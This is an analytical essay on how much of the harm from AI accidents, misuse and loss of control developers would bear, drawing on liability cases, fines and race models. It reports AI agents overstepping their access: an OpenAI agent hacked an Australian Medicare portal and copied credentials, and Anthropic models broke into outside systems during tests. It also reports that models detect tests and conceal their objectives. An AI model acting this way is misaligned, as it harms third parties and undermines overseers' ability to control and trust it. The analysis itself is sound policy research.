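Customers punish a company only if they can leave. CrowdStrike kept most of its customers, partly because replacing security software across a large company is slow and expensive. Leaving is easier for a chatbot user, but probably not for a business that has built its operations around one developer's agents.

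A regulator's power to stop operations may be the strongest of these influences, because a developer in a race can lose the prize if it has to pause for a few months. Governments may hesitate to use this power, though. San Francisco could do without Cruise's cars, but a government that relies on a developer's models for its defence might prefer to rescue the company, as Japan rescued TEPCO.

### The Medicare breach

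The clearest recent case of an AI developer harming an outsider is a small one. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

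The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes a post in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agent ran commands on the server, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached medical records. The case could count as an accident or as mild misalignment, but not as misuse, because nobody asked the agent to break in.

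The harm so far has mostly been the extra work created for other people. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had to confirm and close the vulnerability and find out what the agent had done, with analysts working overnight. The breach also led to a government taskforce and a review across several agencies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, asked people in government how much staff time the response had taken and how much other work it had delayed, but nobody could say.

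OpenAI is spending over $500,000 a day to review its agents' past activity, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). The review extends far beyond Australia. It covers 50 petabytes of records and had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations by early October. At that rate, a 60-day review would cost about $30 million, or $300,000 for each of those organisations. A year-long review would cost about $180 million, which is 0.6% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise.

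OpenAI has also promised support for the affected agencies, an Australian task force and money for cyber defence from its $1 billion global fund. The fund shouldn't count as a cost of the breach, because OpenAI announced it on 3 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026), about three weeks before the breach became public. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes it as subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools, which costs the company less than $1 billion in cash and may win it customers.

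So the share can't be calculated yet. It could easily exceed 100%, since the direct harm was small and the review is expensive. But OpenAI chose to do the review, partly because its agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Stone says OpenAI also paused some work with its most capable models while it checked its controls. In a race, that delay could cost more than everything else combined.

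OpenAI has so far faced no legal penalty for its Medicare breach in Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November, Albanese didn't directly answer when journalists asked whether the company had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. The government now plans a regulator that can impose "significant penalties". Its review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

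The case also shows how much a victim depends on the developer for evidence. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but by the end of the month the company was saying that the agent had retrieved some. If the agency had wanted to sue, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agent did.

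### When an accident hurts rivals

An accident also hurts the responsible firm's competitors if people blame the technology rather than the firm. Investors blamed CrowdStrike for the outage it caused, and shares in its rival SentinelOne rose that day. California suspended Cruise's permits but not Waymo's, and Waymo went on to expand. In both cases, private risk is the better assumption, and competitors may even have gained.

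After the Fukushima accident, by contrast, shares in other electricity companies with nuclear plants fell more sharply than shares in those without, even though the accident had not damaged these companies' plants, according to Kawashima and Takeda (2012) in *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices of electric power utilities in Japan*. Companies with the same type of reactor as Fukushima Daiichi did no worse than other nuclear companies, so investors seem to have worried about nuclear power in general. The comparison between companies with and without nuclear plants is rough because few Japanese utilities had none.

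Later events justified the worry. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was offline, including the undamaged ones. Under the government's plan, other electricity companies would also pay about ¥3.9 trillion towards the cost of the accident. This was 18% of the total and more than TEPCO's shareholders had lost, though the companies could pass some of it on to their customers.

The Medicare breach had this effect to a small degree. Parliament called executives from Microsoft, Anthropic and Google to the same hearings as OpenAI, and the planned regulator would cover all of them. If a moderate AI accident led to rules for the whole industry, rivals could well suffer a loss of the same order as the responsible developer's. In the two-developer race of the previous section, a loss to the rival makes both developers less careful unless their own losses are already large enough to make them choose complete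 safety.

### Why developers would pay less for misuse

When someone misuses a product to commit a crime, courts often treat that person's decision as the main cause of the harm, even if a company made the crime easier. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court decided that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the terrorists' organisation use their platforms. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun makers, whom a federal law protects from most claims over criminal misuse of their products.

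The victim also has to work out which model the attacker used and show that it made a difference. The victim can't tell from malicious software which AI helped to write it, and the developer can argue that the attacker would have managed with another model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. Anthropic knew this from monitoring its own service, so the company with the best evidence of misuse is also the one that might have to pay for it. A strict liability rule could therefore give developers a reason not to monitor for misuse.

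Attribution is hardest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anybody can then run the model on their own computers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power, and that the developer often can't monitor what they do. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but a developer can't recall copies of a model that criminals have already downloaded.

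There is also no good data on the total harm, which is needed to calculate the share developers would pay. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

The opioid industry is the best-known example of an industry that did pay for the misuse of its products. American manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, much of it over many years. Florence, Luo and Rice (2021) estimated that opioid addiction and fatal overdoses cost the United States $1.02 trillion in 2017. The settlements are about 5% of that one year's harm, and less than 1% of the total if the harm continued at that level for more than five years. The companies didn't cause all of this harm, since much of it came from illegal drugs. But they faced claims from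 thousands of local governments that had good records of what the companies had sold, and victims of AI misuse would probably lack such records.

Experts see a similar mismatch in AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them each other's answers between rounds. The experts considered the developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities most responsible for addressing the risks, and users and the general public most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, meaning that the people who control a risk are not those who suffer from it. The survey measures opinions about who should act, not how much a developer would pay.

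### What courts have decided about AI developers

The lawsuits that have gone furthest are about harm to a chatbot's own users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case and let her pursue the claim that the app was a defectively designed product. Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement costs the developer something but sets no precedent for later cases.

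The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI replied that his death resulted from misuse of the product, because its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm and don't allow minors to use it without a parent's consent. If courts widely accepted this defence, a developer could reduce its liability by writing stricter terms without making its model safer.

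Claims by third parties are closer to those that would follow catastrophic misuse. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her and then himself. Adams was not the user and had not agreed to any terms of use. But the case involves a single victim, and there is a complete record of the conversations, which would be missing if somebody used an open model to attack a power grid.

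The largest known payment by an AI developer was for pirating books, not for misuse of its AI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, because it had downloaded pirated copies. AI developers can therefore face very large claims, but most victims of misuse lack the advantages these authors had. Anthropic had done the copying itself, the law set damages for each work, and a list of the books existed.

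### Proposals to shield developers

Some proposals would lower developers' share of the cost of misuse even further. In Ball's plan, developers could volunteer for oversight by private bodies, which the government would authorise and supervise. A developer that met their standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over misuse by its customers. Several bodies would compete, and the plan has safeguards against a race to the bottom.

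This would make developers fear losing a certificate rather than being sued. It could be a good trade if lawsuits over misuse mostly fail anyway, because developers would accept real inspections to escape a small risk. It would be a bad one if the private bodies became lenient to attract developers, since nothing else would then make a developer pay for misuse.

Other proposals would require less of developers in return for protection from liability. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided that the developers publish certain information. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a 2026 bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for "critical harms", the cases where the harm to outsiders is greatest. To qualify, developers would have to publish safety reports and must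 not have acted intentionally or recklessly.

### Fines and insurance

Several new laws let governments fine AI developers, but the American fines are tiny next to the disasters that the laws are about.

| Law | Largest fine | Harm the law is concerned with | Fine divided by $1 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | 0.1% |
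| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Mass casualties, or $1 billion in damage | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No monetary threshold, and one death can count as a serious incident | 90% for a firm with a turnover of $30 billion |

The fines are for breaking rules, such as failing to publish a safety framework or report an incident, not for causing harm, so a developer that followed every rule might pay no fine for a disaster it caused. Breaking several rules could lead to larger fines than the table shows, and victims can still sue under ordinary law. New York's act takes effect in January 2027.

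The European fine is large enough to matter for a moderate accident. A firm with a turnover of $30 billion could owe $900 million, but this is 0.9% of $100 billion in harm. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Judging by the Cruise case, that power could deter a developer more than the fine would.

Developers can get little insurance cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million would be 30% of the $1 billion threshold in the American laws and 0.3% of $100 billion, one of the levels at which Saeri and colleagues count a financial loss as catastrophic.

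Insurers have also been reducing what ordinary policies cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any claim connected with AI. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Businesses left without cover may bear the losses themselves, or they may press developers for better contract terms, which would raise the developers' share of the losses.

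More insurance would help victims, but it would make developers more careful only if insurers could identify the careless ones and charge them more.

### Likely shares for accidents and misuse

The ranges below are judgements based on these cases, assuming late-2026 law in the United States and Europe. They cover the permanent losses to a developer's owners.

| Kind of disaster | Judged internalized share |
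|---|---|
| Small accident with known victims and a regulator willing to stop operations | 50% to well over 100% |
| Large accident that the developer could afford to pay for | 3% to 40% |
| Accident that does far more harm than the developer is worth | 1% to 15% |
| Large-scale misuse of a model that the developer runs itself | 0% to 5% |
| Large-scale misuse of a model with published weights | 0% to 1% |

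For a large accident that the developer could afford to pay for, the lower half of the range is more likely. CrowdStrike's contracts are typical of the software industry, while BP's payments depended on a special law and a waived cap. A share near 40% would require physical injuries on a large scale, proof of gross negligence or a new liability law.

If the harm far exceeds what the developer is worth, the most it can lose is its own value. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of harm could bear at most 5% of the harm. A state rescue would reduce that share further, although TEPCO's owners still lost most of their money when the state rescued the company.

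The figures for misuse are the least certain, because no court has ruled on an AI-enabled attack that did billions of dollars of damage. A single ruling that developers must guard against foreseeable criminal use could push the share of the damage they pay above 5%, and a broad liability shield could bring it close to zero.

Even in the middle of these ranges, a disaster would cost a developer little compared with a large prize. If the developer paid for 3% of the harm, a $100 billion disaster would cost it $3 billion, or 0.6% of a $500 billion prize. In the previous section's example, developers did not choose complete safety until a disaster would cost them three times the value of the prize.

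## How much developers would lose from misalignment

Misalignment could lead to two kinds of disaster. In a limited loss of control, a system does damage until people stop it. The developer survives, and others bear most of the harm. In a global catastrophe, nobody regains control, and the developer's owners and staff lose everything along with everyone else. The developer bears a small share of the total harm in both cases. But its own loss is a small fraction of the prize for winning the race in a limited loss of control, while in a global catastrophe the people making the decisions may value their loss at many times the prize.

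### A limited loss of control

Small incidents have already happened. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that describes an American company's business and risks before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Like OpenAI's Medicare breach, these incidents are borderline cases between accident and misalignment.

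In a serious case, a misaligned system might copy itself onto other companies' computers and disrupt them for weeks, doing $100 billion of harm. The developer couldn't blame a criminal user, as it could after misuse. But many victims would have lost only money, and courts often don't compensate purely financial losses. If the developer paid for 3% of the harm, the same share as CrowdStrike did, it would lose $3 billion.

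A suspension could cost Anthropic much more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Mills adds that some of its computing contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. If a regulator took its models off the market for three months, Anthropic would lose about $17 billion in revenue and still have to pay for many of the computers. The lost revenue and the $3 billion together are about 20% of the $100 billion harm. If the harm were $1 trillion and Anthropic again paid for 3%, its losses would be about 5% of the harm.

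For a limited loss of control on this scale, 2% to 25% seems a reasonable range for the share, though it could exceed 100% if customers never came back. But even a $20 billion loss is only 1.5% of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion market value, a rough measure of the prize because it reflects the profits investors expect. In the earlier race between two developers, if a developer's own loss is 1.5% of the prize, the safety level under private risk rises from 0.25 to only about 0.27.

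Rivals would probably suffer too. Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 that a serious incident with any company's frontier AI is a risk to its business, even if its own models do no harm (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

### Two ways to measure a global catastrophe

One way to calculate a developer's internalized share of a global catastrophe is to divide the company's value by the total harm in dollars. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). The $1.5 trillion in other reports is a fully diluted figure, which includes shares the company may still have to issue (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026).

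UBS put the world's household wealth at about $454 trillion at the end of 2022, so $500 trillion is a plausible round figure for 2026. But wealth leaves out the value people place on staying alive. Economists estimate that value from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. American government agencies use roughly $13 million per life. For the world as a whole, $1 million per life is a cautious assumption, because people in poorer countries have less to spend on safety.

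The other way is to count lives directly and compare one decision-maker with a world of 8 billion people.

| How to count the harm | Loss to the developer or decision-maker | Total harm | Internalized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household wealth | $1.3 trillion | $500 trillion | 0.26%, or 1 part in 385 |
| Lives at $1 million each | $1.3 trillion | $8,000 trillion | 0.016%, or 1 part in 6,200 |
| Lives at $13 million each | $1.3 trillion | $104,000 trillion | 0.001%, or 1 part in 80,000 |
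| Number of lives | 1 life | 8 billion lives | 1 part in 8 billion |

The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of about 20 million, but the share is tiny in every row.

### Why the own loss could still deter

A selfish decision-maker would compare their own death with what they hope to gain, not with everyone else's deaths. They can't lose more than everything they have, so a purely selfish chief executive would consider a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people, including themselves, no worse than dying in a car crash.

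The company also can't lose more than it is worth, which is about one prize if the prize is measured by the company's value. In the two-developer race with shared risk, the risk of disaster is still 50% when a developer's own loss equals one prize, and complete safety requires a loss of three prizes. The loss could be that large only if it included what people would lose personally.

The highest risk of death a person would accept in return for certain victory shows how many prizes their survival is worth to them. Someone who would accept at most 25% values their survival at three prizes, because a 25% chance of losing three balances a 75% chance of gaining one. A limit of 10% means nine prizes, and a limit of 1% means 99. So in the two-developer race, anybody who would refuse a 25% chance of death in return for victory would choose complete safety. If cutting corners helped more, with k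 at 5 instead of 2, the cutoff would be 10%.

Most people would surely refuse both gambles, which is a strong reason to expect developers to be careful if they would suffer the catastrophe too. This should be especially true of people who are already rich, since more money would change little in their lives. Even slight concern for others makes the loss far larger. Someone who values a stranger's life at a millionth of their own would count 8 billion deaths as 8,000 times worse than their own death alone.

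In Gan's model, the labs race partly because they can lose only their commercial stakes. When one lab slows down, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A chief executive who believed those numbers and considered their own death a loss at least half as large as the prize would do better to slow down alone, even if that meant giving up any chance of winning.

However, the prize may be worth more than money to some people. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, Elon Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Others hope that AI will cure diseases in time to save them. A 60-year-old has roughly a 1% chance of dying within a year. If they expected AI to remove that risk, a one-year delay would be in their own interest only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one percentage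 point.

### What a rival does to the calculation

Suppose the head of a lab believes that the race carries a 20% risk of extinction while their lab takes part, and that the lab has a one-in-three chance of winning. A rival's safe victory would neither help nor harm them. Whether they should leave the race depends on how dangerous it would be without them:

| Risk of extinction if the lab leaves | Risk added by staying | The head should leave if their own death is worse than |
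|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 percentage points | 1.3 prizes |
| 15% | 5 percentage points | 5.3 prizes |
| 19% | 1 percentage point | 27 prizes |
| 21% | −1 percentage point | No loss is large enough |

Someone who values their survival nine times as much as the prize would leave in the first two cases and stay in the other two. Staying carries a 20% chance of death in all four cases, so someone can be very afraid of extinction and still have a selfish reason to continue. In the last case, they believe their lab is the safer one, so a greater fear of death gives them a reason to race harder.

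### What the people in charge say

Several heads of AI companies put the risk well above what most people would accept for themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20% in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a figure in July 2025 but said the risk was definitely not zero and probably not negligible.

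Staff have made similar statements. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%.

Anthropic's main reason for continuing corresponds to the last row of the table above. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the constitution for Claude models, in which Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

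CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, lists arguments on both sides, including that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that its commercial success gives it influence over policy. But CA23 thinks the company's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to pause for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

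Other critics say Anthropic's actions don't match its warnings. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) points out that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet races to build it first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without this kind of self-improvement, and it won't pace its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

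Unusually for a company selling shares, Anthropic warns in its S-1 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that people within the company share this concern. It adds that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Ortutay reports that the risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in rival SpaceX's.

Most of those pages are about threats to investors, though. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The law is part of the reason. The State of AI, a website, points out that risk factors exist to warn investors that they might lose money, and that the rules were written on the assumption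 that the worst outcome is financial.

These statements are weak evidence of how developers weigh their losses. A company has a legal reason to disclose every risk it can think of, because investors may sue over one it left out. Talk of extinction can also make a product sound powerful. And a chief executive who sincerely believes in a 20% risk may continue for any of several reasons, each implying a different remedy: the prize seems enormous, rivals would continue anyway, or the danger doesn't feel real from day to day.

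### Whether the danger depends on who wins

In Tan's game, a shared disaster does not affect a developer's decision because it is equally likely no matter which developer deploys. This assumption is partly realistic, since the leading labs use similar methods and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken into outsiders' systems.

A lab also can't easily know that its own system is safer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain that developers can reward a system for what it does without knowing why it does it. Systems can often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently during them. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. CA23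 considers Anthropic's models clearly better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary use, but that may be weak evidence about a much more capable system.

However, equally competent labs can add different amounts of danger. Gan distinguishes between the danger of having a capable model in use, which adds up month by month, and the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. A lab that trains a stronger model adds danger of the second kind, even if its rivals would be no safer in its place. Race models in which everyone suffers but developers choose their own level of care, such as Armstrong and colleagues', therefore fit global misalignment better than Tan's does. In those models, developers take more care when they would lose more themselves.

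That effect depends on developers believing in the danger, and one sceptic may be enough to undo it. Tan connects the race to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the most optimistic person to act when any one of several people can act alone. If the heads of five labs put the risk at 1%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, the one who puts it at 1% has the least reason to slow down, and the others may feel they have to keep up.

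### A loss nobody can sue over

If a company caused human extinction, neither it nor its managers would ever face a lawsuit, so legal liability would add nothing to the company's own loss. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the harm from even a survivable catastrophe.

The stock market doesn't make up for this. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if humanity survives, and there is a 20% chance of extinction. An investor may well pay the full $100 rather than $80, because the money they would keep by not buying the share would also be worthless after extinction. Only the outcomes where humanity survives affect the choice, so extinction cancels out of the share price much as it cancels out of Tan's game. A limited loss of control doesn't cancel out, because investors who had kept their cash would be better off than shareholders.

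The share sale is consistent with this. Three weeks after its warnings about extinction became public, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares above its proposed price range, according to Inquisitr. But investors may simply have thought extinction was unlikely.

Tan cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that people who recognise a greater risk of extinction come to care less about the future and so invest less in preventing extinction. A company that followed only its share price and its legal duties would give extinction little weight, so restraint would have to come from people who don't want to die.

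### Owners and staff who would also die

Many shareholders have a financial reason to want caution because they also own other assets. Suppose a gamble would double a company's value but add some risk of extinction. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company would gain financially, on average, if the added risk was below 50%. A pension fund with 2% of its assets in the company would gain 2% overall, so it should refuse any added risk above about 2%.

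But pension funds don't control Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company's seven founders will together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust generally appoints a majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. This allows the board to put safety before profit, but the board decides when to do so.

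Employees hold a class of shares that lets them vote only on limited matters. They may have more influence than this suggests, because Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Worried staff couldn't use this power to stop the founders, though, because they would need the founders' support.

Staff can also resign, but an employee who leaves because of extinction risk is no safer afterwards, and the staff who remain may be less worried about the risk. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. A lab could slow considerably if many key researchers left together, but the race would slow only if rivals didn't hire them or use the delay to get ahead.

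### What a survivable disaster would change

A first disaster that people survived could make developers more afraid of the next one. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a global financial crash and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Tan thinks such a disaster wouldn't slow the race by itself, because a larger shared loss still cancels out, but makes an exception for one severe enough to lead to liability rules or prize sharing.

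Disasters have often led governments to adopt new rules. In 1937 a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and within a year Congress required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which helped make BP pay for so much of the harm from Deepwater Horizon 20 years later, so Exxon's disaster directly increased BP's loss from its own. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, countries took only five months to adopt a convention on notifying each other of such accidents.

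The record is mixed. Congress failed to raise the Oil Pollution Act's liability cap after Deepwater Horizon, even though the spill had shown how low the cap was. These laws also applied to companies that a government could control, not to rival states, so the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a closer comparison for a race between the United States and China. The crisis frightened both superpowers into setting up a hotline and banning most nuclear tests within a year, but the world's stock of nuclear weapons had more than doubled by 1986.

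Politicians have already reacted to AI incidents and warnings. Australia planned a new regulator after the fairly minor Medicare breach. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence after the warnings of September 2026. It is much easier to get politicians to call for rules than to pass rules that slow anyone down, but a disaster with many victims would put far more pressure on governments.

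A disaster would also provide evidence of the danger. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. If a disaster raised a lab head's estimate of extinction risk from 1% to 10%, and they valued their survival at nine times the prize, their expected loss would rise from 0.09 to 0.9 of the prize. That could change their behaviour if slowing down would reduce the risk. But engineers might fix the visible fault and convince everyone that the problem was solved. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done.

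Tan's prediction seems too pessimistic for companies under one government and more plausible for rival states. In both cases, there may be too little time to act on a warning. Gan's model assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month race, and the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months to pass. A warning would therefore be most useful early, but early systems are less able to cause a disaster large enough to change the law.
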